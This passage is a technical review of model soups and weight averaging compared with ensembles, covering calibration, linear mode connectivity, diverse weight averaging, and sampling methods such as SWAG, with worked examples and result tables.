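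The approximation helps explain why soups do so well on ImageNet. Models fine-tuned with moderate learning rates lie in a bowl-shaped region of low loss, and accurate classifiers are confident on most images, so the ensemble has little advantage. The approximation is less useful for prediction, because measuring the curvature requires evaluating the soup at several mixing weights, which already gives its loss. It also covers only two models and an ensemble that averages logits.

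More importantly for reliability, the approximation covers only loss on labelled data after a correction for overall confidence, so it does not predict whether a soup will be calibrated without that correction or how uncertain it will be about inputs outside the known classes. The variance term is also largest on the inputs where the soup is least certain, which are where people most need a good uncertainty estimate.

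### The calibration test

Training settings can affect calibration, so Wortsman and colleagues tested it on 20 CLIP models that differed only in random seed. They compared uniform soups with ensembles of the same models and measured ECE using bins with equal numbers of predictions. Both methods improved accuracy, but only ensembling improved calibration.

Wortsman and colleagues do not explain the difference, but a likely reason is that an ensemble loses confidence only where its members' predictions disagree. A soup merges its members into a single model, so it has no separate predictions to compare.

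Suppose that in a two-class problem, one model predicts class A with a logit gap of 4, a confidence of 0.98, and another predicts class B with a gap of 2, a confidence of 0.88. Averaging their logits gives a gap of 1 and a confidence of 0.73 in A. Averaging their probabilities gives a confidence of 0.55 in A. The soup is a single network that computes its own logit gap. If that gap is 3, the soup's confidence is 0.95, and this is not averaged with a less confident or opposing prediction.

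If the logits changed linearly between the two models, the soup's gap would be exactly 1 and the soup would be as well calibrated as an ensemble that averages logits. Wortsman and colleagues say their ensembles do average logits, so the difference in calibration suggests that the logits did not change linearly enough, even though the soup and the ensemble had similar accuracy. A soup can therefore choose the same class as an ensemble on most images but with different confidence.

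Because a soup has no separate members, it makes only one prediction, and the entropy difference that ensembles use to estimate epistemic uncertainty is always zero. Adjusting the soup's confidence cannot change this. The entropy of its prediction can still serve as an uncertainty score, as with any single classifier, but a score based on disagreement needs additional predictions, which some later methods provide with extra computation.

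The test was limited to one pre-trained model and the least varied kind of ingredients. A greedy soup from a broad search may behave differently, because it can include models trained with mixup or label smoothing, which tend to lower confidence.

### Temperature scaling

A developer can calibrate the soup after averaging. If the soup is overconfident on most inputs, temperature scaling could remove much of its disadvantage on ordinary test images with very little extra compute.

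Fitting the temperature after averaging also makes sense, because one taken from a single ingredient may not suit the average. Khan and colleagues mixed Laya's original weights with those of a fine-tuned version and used the fine-tuned version's temperature throughout. The fine-tuned model had an accuracy of 92.6% and an ECE of 4.0%, while an equal mixture had an accuracy of 89.6% and an ECE of 16.8%. The problem may be smaller among models that have all been fine-tuned, since the average of the four models with different skills had an ECE of 2.6% at the same temperature.

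A fair comparison would also calibrate the ensemble after averaging. Rahaman and Thiery found that pooling well-calibrated networks produces an underconfident ensemble. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) found the same in ensembles that predict the phases of El Niño, and temperature scaling corrected it. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) gives a similar warning about calibrating members separately.

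This changes how to interpret Wortsman and colleagues' result. If the members are already calibrated, a method that barely changes their confidence may harm calibration less than one that lowers it. It would be more useful to compare a soup and an ensemble that each have their own temperature. Wortsman and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the models before combining them, so their result does not provide this comparison.

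Weaknesses would remain even after such a comparison. Scaling changes the order of a model's confidences little or not at all, so it cannot help if the soup is as confident about an ambiguous image as about a clear one.

The other weakness is distribution shift. Ovadia and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on clean images stopped working on shifted ones, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports the same failure in models for satellite images. With heavy cloud added to the images, a temperature fitted on clear ones changed one model's ECE from 40.0% to 40.3%. Ensembles helped but still left large calibration errors. Their members were separate classifiers on top of a pre-trained model, so they may have been less diverse than networks trained from scratch. Temperature scaling can therefore make a soup a reasonable substitute for an ensemble on familiar data, but it gives little reason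 to trust the soup's confidence under distribution shift.

### Better calibration in semantic segmentation

Sämann, Hammam and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Predictive Performance and Calibration by Weight Fusion in Semantic Segmentation*, reported the opposite of Wortsman and colleagues' calibration result. They trained networks to assign every pixel of a street scene to a class, and combined two at a time:

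$$\bar\theta=\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2.$$

The researchers searched for the best $\alpha$ in steps of 0.05. It was often close to 0.1, so the result was mostly one network with a small contribution from another. When the two networks contributed equally, small objects such as traffic lights and people began to disappear from the predictions. The researchers describe the networks as trained from scratch with different seeds, but DeepLabV3+, the network in most of their experiments, started from layers pre-trained on ImageNet.

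The next table gives their results for DeepLabV3+, trained on the BDD100K driving dataset. The accuracy measure, mIoU, is the number of pixels correctly assigned to a class divided by the number that either the network or the labels assign to it, averaged over classes. The last four columns give results on a different dataset, recorded in difficult conditions.

| Model | mIoU (%) | ECE (%) | ECE (%): fog | ECE (%): night | ECE (%): rain | ECE (%): snow |
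|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, average | 61.1 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 23.1 | 19.8 | 21.4 |
| Two networks, averaged weights | 62.2 | 13.0 | 18.5 | 18.9 | 18.9 | 20.7 |
| Two networks, ensemble | 62.0 | 14.9 | 23.9 | 26.9 | 23.2 | 24.9 |
| Three networks, averaged weights | 62.3 | 13.1 | 19.3 | 19.2 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| Three networks, ensemble | 62.4 | 14.4 | 17.8 | 21.0 | 18.3 | 20.2 |
| Four networks, ensemble | 62.9 | 15.9 | 17.0 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.7 |

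On ordinary images, averaged weights had a lower ECE than the ensembles and a similar mIoU, although the ensemble of four had the highest mIoU. Under distribution shift, averaged weights had little advantage over single networks except at night. The ensemble of three was better calibrated than the weight average of three in fog, rain and snow. The ensemble of two did worse than the single networks in these three conditions and at night, which shows how much these results depend on the networks chosen.

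The improvement was also largely limited to one architecture. Averaging two DeepLabV3+ networks lowered the ECE from 11.2% to 4.1% on Cityscapes, another driving dataset. It fell from 13.9% to 13.2% for HRNet, another convolutional network, and from 3.1% to 3.0% for Segmenter, a Transformer.

These ECE figures are not comparable with the ImageNet ones because Sämann and colleagues' formula averages over bins without weighting them by their number of predictions. If 95% of pixels fall into one perfectly calibrated bin and the other 5% are spread over nine bins that are each off by 20 points, the usual ECE is 1%, but the unweighted average is 18%. The few pixels the network is unsure about therefore dominate the measure.

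The size of the improvement is also uncertain. One of the paper's tables implies an average ECE of 6.5% for the four single DeepLabV3+ networks on BDD100K, and another gives 19.4%. Both imply the same mIoU of 61.14%, so they seem to describe the same networks and test images.

Sämann and colleagues gave rare classes extra weight in training, which encourages a network to predict them too often. In the DeepLabV3+ experiments, averaging raised precision by two to three points and lowered recall by more than one, so the network made fewer false detections but missed more real objects. The averaged network may have become better calibrated by partly correcting this bias, which would not require it to reproduce an ensemble's disagreement. A classifier trained on ImageNet without such weights would have no similar bias to correct.

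Later evidence is also mixed. *LT-Soups* (2025), a method for datasets where some classes have very few examples, calls better calibration an inherent advantage of merging models. But it averages models fine-tuned on subsets with different class balances and compares the result with ordinary fine-tuning, so the choice of training data could account for some of the improvement. In graph networks, *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* found that soups usually gave worse predictions and worse uncertainty estimates than a single model. Because averaging weights can improve or worsen calibration, depending on the models and their training, developers have to measure it for each soup.

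## When averaged weights behave like an ensemble, and when they fail

Averaging weights made Wortsman and colleagues' CLIP models more accurate but badly hurt some of their BERT models, and its effect on calibration varied between groups of networks. The results depend largely on where the networks lie in weight space, which has one dimension for each weight. If they lie close together in one region of low loss, averaging their weights gives nearly the same outputs as averaging their predictions. Otherwise, the averaged network can perform far worse than any of the original networks.

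### Why two good networks can have a useless average

Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. As Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a network with L hidden layers of n units each therefore has $(n!)^L$ equivalent arrangements. A single layer of ten units has about 3.6 million.

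Networks trained from different random weights may arrange their hidden units differently. Suppose one network has two hidden units, which copy the non-negative inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, and returns $3x_1-x_2$. Another network computes the same function with the units in the opposite order. Averaging their weights gives a network in which each hidden unit has the value $(x_1+x_2)/2$ and an outgoing weight of 1, so the output is $x_1+x_2$. For the inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2), both original networks, and therefore an ensemble of them, return 5 and 1, but the averaged network returns 3 each time.

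Even with matching units, two networks can lie in separate regions of low loss with a region of high loss between them. The usual measure is the loss barrier,

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\mathcal L\bigl((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\bigr)-\tfrac12\bigl(\mathcal L(\theta_A)+\mathcal L(\theta_B)\bigr).$$

Two networks are linearly mode connected if the loss barrier on the straight line between their weights is close to zero. Independently trained networks often have a curved path of low loss between them even when the straight line crosses a barrier, but the curved path doesn't help with averaging because the average of the weights lies on the straight line.

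### How a shared start removes the barrier

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested how much training two networks must share to end up linearly connected. They copied a network, trained the two copies with different data orders and augmentations, and measured the error along the line between their final weights. They called the original network stable if the error barrier was about zero. According to *Model Merging* (2026), they found that standard vision networks become stable early in training, after which copies trained on differently ordered data end up in the same linearly connected region.

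Pre-training usually provides more than enough shared training. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found that models trained from the same pre-trained weights stay in one basin of low loss, remain close together and have similar features. Song and Zheng suggest that pre-training gives each hidden unit a role and fine-tuning preserves it, so averaging combines units with the same role.

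They also give a limit on the damage. If the slope of the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and both models are at points where the slope is about zero, then

$$\mathcal L\!\left(\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right)-\frac{\mathcal L(\theta_1)+\mathcal L(\theta_2)}{2}\ \le\ \frac{L}{8}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2.$$

Halving the distance between the models cuts the limit to a quarter of its value. Networks trained from separate random starts are so far apart that the limit guarantees almost nothing.

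### Why a nearby average resembles an ensemble

A low loss shows that the averaged network works, but not that it gives the same outputs as an ensemble. For that, one needs a first-order expansion, which replaces the network near the average by a linear function of its weights. Let $\bar\theta$ be the average of the M weight vectors and $\delta_m=\theta_m-\bar\theta$ the deviation of model $m$. If the network's output is smooth in its weights,

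$$f(x;\theta_m)=f(x;\bar\theta)+\nabla f(x;\bar\theta)^\top\delta_m+O(\|\delta_m\|^2).$$

The deviations add up to zero, because they are measured from the mean. Averaging over the models therefore removes the linear term:

$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M f(x;\theta_m)=f(x;\bar\theta)+O(\Delta^2),$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest deviation. The left side is the ensemble and the first term on the right is the averaged network.

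The toy network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$ shows how the error grows as the averaged networks get farther apart. With an input of 1, the networks $a=b=1.1$ and $a=b=0.9$ return 1.21 and 0.81, with a mean of 1.01. Averaging their weights gives a network that returns 1.00, a gap of 0.01. The networks $a=b=1$ and $a=b=-1$ are ten times as far apart, and their gap is 1, which is a hundred times as large.

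This argument gives better reason to expect averaged weights to match an ensemble's accuracy than its calibration. When an ensemble averages probabilities, disagreement among its members lowers its confidence, and this second-order effect is the same size as the terms that the expansion drops. Even if a network's logits changed exactly linearly with its weights, averaging the weights would match only an ensemble that averages logits, which is usually more confident than one that averages probabilities.

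### Diverse Weight Averaging

Rame, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, used the resemblance to work out which models to average. Their method, DiWA, trains several models independently from one shared start, with different hyperparameters, and averages their weights. For squared error, the expected error over random training runs is

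$$\text{bias}^2+\frac{1}{M}\,\text{var}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}+O(\Delta^2).$$

The first three terms are the error of an ensemble of M models. The variance of an average of M predictions is $\frac1M$ times the variance of one prediction plus $\frac{M-1}{M}$ times the covariance between two of them. The last term, locality, is the error introduced by averaging weights instead of predictions.

Suppose the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance 0.10, so a single model has an expected error of 0.14. Ten models with a covariance of 0.02 have an ensemble error of $0.04+0.01+0.018=0.068$. If the models are more alike and the covariance is 0.08, the error is 0.122, and adding more such models cannot bring it below 0.12.

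Bias is the error that remains in the average over all possible runs, so adding runs leaves it unchanged. Rame and colleagues connect it to correlation shift, a change in the relation between inputs and labels. If most training images of cows show grass and every run learns to recognize cows by the grass, every run will fail on cows at the beach. Reducing this error requires different data or a different way of training.

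Variance falls as the number of runs grows, and it matters most under diversity shift, when the inputs are of a new kind, such as sketches given to a network trained on photographs. The training data do not determine how the network should treat such inputs, so different runs treat them differently. DiWA should therefore help most with this kind of shift.

Covariance is low when the runs make different errors. Rame and colleagues argue that separate runs with different hyperparameters are more diverse than checkpoints saved during one run, which is why DiWA uses several runs despite the extra compute. But locality requires all the runs to end near one another in weight space, so they must share an initialization and use hyperparameters that don't move them too far from it.

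On DomainBed, a standard benchmark in which researchers train image classifiers on some domains and test them on another, DiWA consistently improved on the best earlier results while using only as much compute at inference as a single network. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2024) cites both DiWA and Wortsman and colleagues' work as evidence that averaging weights beats averaging predictions under distribution shift. The decomposition cannot explain why weight averaging would do better, because it treats the weight average as an ensemble plus an error term. DomainBed scores accuracy, so DiWA's results there do not show whether its predictions are well calibrated.

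An older explanation for why weight averaging works is that it finds flat regions of the loss, where small changes in the weights do little harm. Rame and colleagues' conference poster presents evidence against this. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that seeks flat regions directly, found flatter solutions than weight averaging but did worse under distribution shift. Adding SAM to weight averaging also produced flatter solutions that did worse. Rame and colleagues attribute this to the lower diversity of models trained with SAM, which leaves less to gain from averaging them.

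### The conflict between diversity and closeness

Low covariance requires models that behave differently, but locality requires models with similar weights. Starting from the same weights keeps models close together but makes them less diverse. *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022), a survey, describes experiments in which models trained from pre-trained weights made similar mistakes. Models trained from random weights made different mistakes and used different features, but their weights were further apart and in different basins. They would therefore make a better ensemble than the pre-trained models, but a worse soup.

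Moving the models closer together does not settle the conflict, because it reduces the benefit of averaging as well as the approximation error. Over short distances, the difference between two models' predictions is proportional to the distance $d$ between their weights. The gain from averaging the predictions depends on their variance, so it is proportional to $d^2$. The gap between the weight average and the ensemble is also proportional to $d^2$, so halving the distance cuts both to a quarter. Weight averaging works better when the network's outputs change almost linearly from one model to the other, because the models can then disagree considerably before the approximation fails.

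Changing the length of fine-tuning is one way to control the distance. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, merged models that had each learned a different image classification task, using 20 tasks and thousands of fine-tuned models. With ResNet-18 and ResNet-152, the merged model's average loss did not keep falling as fine-tuning got longer, and its performance rose and then fell.

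Li and colleagues explain this with an upper bound on the merged model's error. More training steps reduce the error from incomplete training but increase the error from poor generalisation, which in their bound grows in proportion to the number of steps and the square of the learning rate. Models trained on the same task do not conflict in the way that models trained on different tasks do, so the best training length for an ordinary soup may be longer. The effect of the learning rate agrees with Wortsman and colleagues' finding that including runs with very high learning rates makes a soup worse.

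### Averaging a pre-trained model with its fine-tuned version

Lin and colleagues examined why WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of a pre-trained model and its fine-tuned version, helps under distribution shift. They used CLIP and the same five shifted versions of ImageNet as Wortsman and colleagues. On every shifted set, the averaged model correctly classified a substantial share of images that both the pre-trained and fine-tuned models got wrong. On two sets, this share was larger than the averaged model's entire accuracy gain over the better of those two models.

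One explanation starts from spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Suppose two models classify dogs, cows and camels. Both use the animal's shape, but the first also uses the background and the second also uses the fur. They are shown a dog with brown, camel-like fur standing on grass, where the training data showed cows. The first model gives logits of 0.4 for dog, 0.6 for cow and 0 for camel. The second gives 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both models are wrong, but their averaged logits are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the average correctly predicts dog.

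The same reasoning applies with more features. Suppose each model uses two reliable features and three spurious ones, with no overlap between models, and each spurious feature has a 30% chance of pointing to a given wrong class under distribution shift. The chance that all three of one model's spurious features point to that class, outnumbering its two reliable ones, is 2.7%. The combined model has four reliable features and six spurious ones, so it picks the wrong class only if at least five of the six spurious features point to it, which has a 1.1% chance of happening.

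Lin and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits with 32 coloured patches, whose colours always matched the digit in training but only sometimes in the test. With a moderate shift, two networks trained from different starts were 71.1% and 71.8% accurate, and averaging their outputs gave 78.6%. With the strongest shift, the networks were 26.0% and 26.6% accurate, and averaging gave 29.3%. When the images had only one patch, both networks learned to rely on it, and averaging improved accuracy little.

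These results qualify the rule that averaging cannot help with correlation shift. The patches are a correlation shift, and averaging helped when the networks relied on different patches. The error is bias when every run uses the same spurious feature, but when runs use different features, much of it is variance, which averaging can reduce.

The theory also offers a reason why averaged weights could beat averaged predictions. In Lin and colleagues' simplified model, one set of weights selects features, another turns them into class scores, and the output is the product of the two. Before rescaling, a feature that both models use counts twice as much as a feature that only one uses when predictions are averaged, and four times as much when weights are averaged, because the shared feature is doubled in both sets of weights.

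Suppose the two models share one reliable feature and each has a spurious feature of its own, and both spurious features point to the same wrong class. Averaging the predictions gives a tie, with a score of 2 for each class, while averaging the weights gives the right class 4 and the wrong class 2. If the models instead share the spurious feature and have separate reliable ones, averaging the weights gives the wrong class 4 and the right class 2. The advantage of averaging weights therefore depends on the models sharing mainly features that stay reliable after the shift. Pre-trained and fine-tuned models may often meet this condition, but the theory does not guarantee it.

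### Overconfidence in one of the models

The benefit also depends on the two models having similar confidence. If we triple the second model's logits in the animal example to 1.2, 0 and 1.8, the averages become 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, and the combined prediction is camel, which is wrong. In WiSE-FT, the pre-trained model was well calibrated, but the fine-tuned model was very overconfident under distribution shift. On ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned model was right 37% of the time, with an average confidence above 70%.

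Dividing the fine-tuned model's logits by a temperature cannot fix this directly, because WiSE-FT combines weights and not outputs. Lin and colleagues also found that a temperature fitted on ordinary ImageNet images failed to calibrate the model on shifted ones. Their method, BANG, prevents overconfidence during fine-tuning by using mixup and label smoothing, which trains the model towards a probability below one for the correct class. It then averages the weights as before. These are the accuracies for CLIP ViT-B/16:

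| Model | ImageNet (%) | Mean of five shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 68.3 | 58.1 |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3 | 53.8 |
| Fine-tuned with mixup and label smoothing | 82.9 | 56.6 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 63.0 |
| BANG | 81.6 | 64.9 |

BANG gained 1.9 points on the shifted sets, but it also started from a better fine-tuned model. To isolate the effect of balancing the two models, Lin and colleagues kept the ordinary fine-tuned model and divided its weights by a constant before averaging. With the right constants, this nearly matched BANG, which suggests that most of the gain came from balancing. The comparison shows that a model's calibration before averaging can affect accuracy afterwards, but it does not measure how well calibrated the averaged model is.

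### Averages of separately trained networks

Soups of graph networks are a clear case of failure, usually doing worse than a single model. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* averaged networks that had started from different random weights. On the regression tasks, the averaged network was about as inaccurate as a baseline that ignores the input. On the classification tasks, even the most accurate average was less accurate than the worst single network. The NLL improved in only one case, predicting a molecular property from little data, and there the averaged network gave almost the same uncertainty for every molecule.

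Averaging failed even though these members made nearly identical predictions. They computed almost the same function with different weights, as we would expect from the example with reordered units. Similar predictions are therefore no evidence that two networks' weights are suitable for averaging.

Reordering the units before averaging can help. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, trained 100 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights at each of several widths and grouped them into 50 pairs. In each pair, they reordered the second network's units to bring its weights as close as possible to the first's, then tested weighted averages of the two. For networks with 16 times the usual width, moving about a tenth of the way toward the other network raised accuracy by 0.18 points on average. Without reordering, the same step lowered it by 0.07 points. Moving in a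 random direction had no effect, so the gain depended on moving toward the other network.

Accuracy peaked slightly near each end of the line and fell toward the midpoint. At the usual width and twice that width, the peaks were negligible and large loss barriers remained even after reordering. Kiss and colleagues also compared the mixtures with two-member ensembles, choosing each mixing proportion for its accuracy on held-out images. The table covers the widest networks, partway through training and at the end.

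| Method | Accuracy (%), 60 epochs | NLL, 60 epochs | ECE (%), 60 epochs | Accuracy (%), 250 epochs | NLL, 250 epochs | ECE (%), 250 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 90.0 | 0.310 | 2.8 | 95.0 | 0.235 | 3.3 |
| Mixed weights | 91.3 | 0.259 | 1.4 | 95.2 | 0.222 | 3.1 |
| Mixed logits | 92.4 | 0.229 | 1.4 | 95.8 | 0.185 | 2.6 |
| Mixed probabilities | 92.2 | 0.243 | 2.0 | 95.7 | 0.167 | 1.5 |

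After 60 epochs, mixing weights gave about three quarters of the NLL improvement that mixing probabilities gave, and a lower ECE. After full training, it gave about a fifth of the NLL improvement and hardly changed the ECE. How well averaged weights substitute for an ensemble can therefore change greatly during training, even for the same architecture and data.

An unequal mixture would be a weak ensemble even if weight averaging matched ensembling exactly. For squared error, an ensemble that gives the second model a share $\alpha$ has a lower error than the weighted mean of the two models' errors, by $\alpha(1-\alpha)(f_1-f_2)^2$. The factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ is 0.25 for an equal mixture but only 0.09 when $\alpha$ is 0.1, so mixtures near the peaks could get at most 36% of the benefit that an equal mixture gets from disagreement. The mixtures also did not follow the ensemble closely. Kiss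 and colleagues found that the logits moved in a substantially different direction near the ends of the line, and that the mixtures' predicted probabilities stayed much further from those of an equal ensemble than the probabilities from mixed logits did.

### Reliability tests for merged language models

Developers often merge language models to combine their skills, and usually judge the result by its task performance. Song and Zheng, for example, cite merged models' high rankings on the Open LLM Leaderboard. A merged model can improve on such tests without gaining an ensemble's reliability, just as the fully trained networks in the table became more accurate with almost no change in ECE.

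Fan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging*, tried a particularly difficult case, merging Qwen models of different sizes. They enlarged the smaller model to the larger one's shape, setting most of the new weights to zero so that its behaviour barely changed, and then averaged the two. They tested mixtures of 2% or 4% of one model with the rest from the other. Across 16 benchmarks of mathematics, code, language and knowledge, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored an average of 70.4, the 32-billion-parameter model 74.2, and the best mixture 75.3.

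The gain may partly reflect choosing the best of four mixtures, and a different mixture of the same pair averaged only 70.4, with losses on individual tasks. Performance collapsed when the smaller model contributed between 10% and 90%, as expected for models with a high barrier between them. With a share of 2%, $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ is about 0.02, or 8% of its value for an equal mixture. The gain therefore probably did not come from averaging the two models' independent errors.

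Fan and colleagues tested whether random noise would improve a 3-billion-parameter model as much as mixing in a cut-down version of the 32-billion-parameter one. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the original model scored 64.3%, the model with random noise of similar size 65.7%, and the mixture 72.6%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, noise alone produced about half of the mixture's gain.

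The benchmarks do not measure whether the merged models are less confident when they are more likely to be wrong, and Fan and colleagues leave calibration, robustness and safety to future work. Khan and colleagues tested calibration, but on the much smaller Laya.

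## Adding further predictions to an averaged model

Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging weights improved accuracy but, unlike ensembling, did not improve calibration. A developer can try to improve it by combining the averaged model's predictions with those of a much smaller second network, or by combining predictions from several slightly altered copies of the averaged model. Both methods take extra computation, so they have to work better than temperature scaling, which takes almost none.

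### Pairing a large network with a small one

*Asymmetric Duos* pairs a large image classifier with a "sidekick" that needs only a fraction of the arithmetic. In one of its examples, the large network has 89 million weights, takes 15 GFLOPs per image and is 84.1% accurate on ImageNet, while the small one has 9 million weights, takes 1.6 GFLOPs and is 79.7% accurate. The duo adds the two networks' logits with learned weights $a$ and $b$:

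$$f_{\text{duo}}(x)=a\,f_{\text{large}}(x)+b\,f_{\text{small}}(x).$$

The researchers fitted $a$ and $b$ by minimising the NLL of the combined prediction on the held-out images they had already used to choose fine-tuning settings. Once both networks' logits are saved, this takes seconds. Multiplying $a$ and $b$ by the same number only changes the duo's overall confidence, so the fit includes temperature scaling. Their ratio sets how much weight the sidekick gets relative to the large network. On Caltech 256, a set of photographs of everyday objects, $a$ was up to seven times $b$ when the sidekick was very small. If the sidekick does not help at all, $b$ can fall to zero. With equal weights, which lack this safeguard, the most uneven duos did significantly worse than the large network alone.

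The researchers paired four large networks with many small ones and tested them on ImageNet, Caltech 256 and iWildCam (photographs from automatic wildlife cameras), and on shifted versions of ImageNet and iWildCam. The duos were consistently more accurate than the large network once the sidekick added at least 10% more arithmetic. Smaller sidekicks did not improve accuracy and occasionally reduced it slightly. The duos barely improved the ECE, because the researchers had already temperature-scaled each individual network.

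### Answering only when confident

The larger benefit was in selective classification, where a model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and passes the rest of the inputs to a person. Coverage is the share of inputs the model answers. One measure of performance is the highest coverage at which the answers are still 98% accurate. Another is the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage.

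Suppose a model classifies 1,000 images. Its 600 most confident predictions include 12 errors, and any larger set has an error rate above 2%, so its coverage at 98% accuracy is 60%. If a better confidence score ranks some errors lower, so that the top 700 predictions include only 14 errors, coverage rises to 70% without any change in the predicted classes.

Duos improved both measures even when the sidekick added very little computation. Most of this gain came from better ranking rather than better accuracy. The researchers showed this with a variant that kept the large network's predicted class and used the duo only for confidence. The variant's coverage at 98% accuracy almost always matched the full duo's.

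A two-class example shows how a weaker network can improve the ranking. Suppose the large network has a logit gap of 2.5 on each of two images, which gives a confidence of 0.92. The sidekick has a gap of 2 in favour of the same class on the first image and 2 against it on the second. With $a=0.8$ and $b=0.3$, the duo's gaps are 2.6 and 1.4, so its confidences are 0.93 and 0.80. The duo predicts the same classes as the large network but is less confident about the second image than the first. Temperature scaling could not separate the two images, because it gives equal logits equal confidence.

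*Asymmetric Duos* reports improvements of up to 10–15% in accuracy, uncertainty and selective classification with 10–20% more computation. Its overview figure measures improvement as a share of the distance to a perfect score, so a rise in accuracy from 80% to 82% would count as a 10% improvement.

### What a soup leaves to gain

For the soup test, the researchers fine-tuned 32 copies of one pre-trained network on Caltech 256 with different settings, and the greedy procedure selected five of them for the soup. The soup beat an ordinary fine-tuned network on accuracy and on both measures of selective classification. Adding a sidekick improved all three further.

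Adding a second model's prediction could therefore still improve on the soup alone. The soup's ingredients all came from one pre-trained network, while the second model had a different architecture and its own pre-training, so it probably made different errors.

Temperature scaling would probably provide very little of this gain, because it does not change accuracy and hardly changes the ranking. But results for single networks suggest that scaling alone would bring most of the available improvement in calibration on familiar data, although the soup test did not report ECE. A developer who only needs calibrated probabilities on such data may not need a sidekick, while one who wants to send the most doubtful cases to a person has more reason to add one.

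### Sampling networks around an average

Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, get further predictions from the averaged network itself. Their method, SWAG, averages checkpoints from a single training run, whereas a soup averages the results of separate runs. It also records how the weights varied during the run:

1. Train a network as usual.
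2. Continue training at a constant, fairly high learning rate, so that the weights keep moving around a region of low loss.
3. At regular intervals, usually once per pass over the data, update a running average of each weight and of its square. Store the difference between the current weights and their running average, keeping the last K differences.
4. Fit a Gaussian distribution whose mean is the average of the weights, $\theta_{\text{SWA}}$.
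5. To make a prediction, draw several networks from the Gaussian, run the input through each and average their probabilities.

Each draw has the weights

$$\tilde\theta=\theta_{\text{SWA}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2}z_1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,\hat D z_2,$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ holds the variance of each weight, the columns of $\hat D$ are the K stored differences, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are standard Gaussian noise. The last term accounts for weights that move together. If two weights pass through (1.0, 2.0), (1.2, 2.2) and (0.8, 1.8), separate variances would make (1.2, 1.8) as likely as (1.2, 2.2), although training never came near it. The stored differences make such a combination less likely.

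SWAG needs only one training run, but unlike weight averaging, it requires repeated forward passes. Each draw of the weights needs its own pass, because averaging the draws first would lead back to $\theta_{\text{SWA}}$. Maddox and colleagues used 30 draws in most experiments. In a test on CIFAR-100, SWAG needed about three draws to match the NLL of the plain weight average, which takes one pass. A single draw lies away from the centre of the low-loss region and usually predicts worse than the average, so the first few draws only offset this disadvantage.

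Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales internal values using averages stored during training, need new averages for each set of weights drawn. On ImageNet, Maddox and colleagues recomputed them each time with a tenth of the training images. SWAG also has to store K+2 sets of weights, or 22 if K is 20, though not in GPU memory. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) reduces the storage needed by applying SWAG to small trainable matrices of size $r\times r$. With $r=16$ and K=20, each matrix would need about 5,600 stored numbers.

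### SWAG compared with temperature scaling

The table gives Maddox and colleagues' ECE figures, in per cent, for three kinds of convolutional network.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | Averaged weights | Averaged weights, temperature-scaled | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-164 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
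| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 18.7 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-164 | 10.1 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 4.8 | 6.8 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

SWAG had the lower ECE in three cases and temperature scaling in the other three, one of them by less than 0.1 points. On familiar data, SWAG's 30 forward passes therefore improved calibration little beyond what temperature scaling achieved, which fits only one number but, unlike SWAG, needs held-out data.

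The case for sampling is stronger on unfamiliar data. When Maddox and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on STL-10, which has similar classes but different images, temperature scaling failed to calibrate the averaged network, while SWAG improved calibration substantially. They also trained a network on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and measured how far apart the entropies of its predictions were for familiar and unfamiliar classes. The separation was 3.14 with ordinary training. Averaging the weights reduced it to 1.68, and sampling around the average with SWAG raised it to 3.31. Temperature scaling reduced the ordinary network's separation to 2.98.

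Ensembles needed far fewer passes than SWAG to reach a similar NLL. With PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, SWAG had an NLL of 0.660, an ensemble of three 0.692 and an ensemble of five 0.648. The ensemble of five takes five times as much training but uses five passes per image instead of SWAG's 30. An ensemble of three SWAG models did best, at 0.618. Maddox and colleagues recommend SWAG mainly when training time is limited but inference time may not be, whereas a soup is attractive in the opposite situation.

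### Tests on realistic distribution shifts

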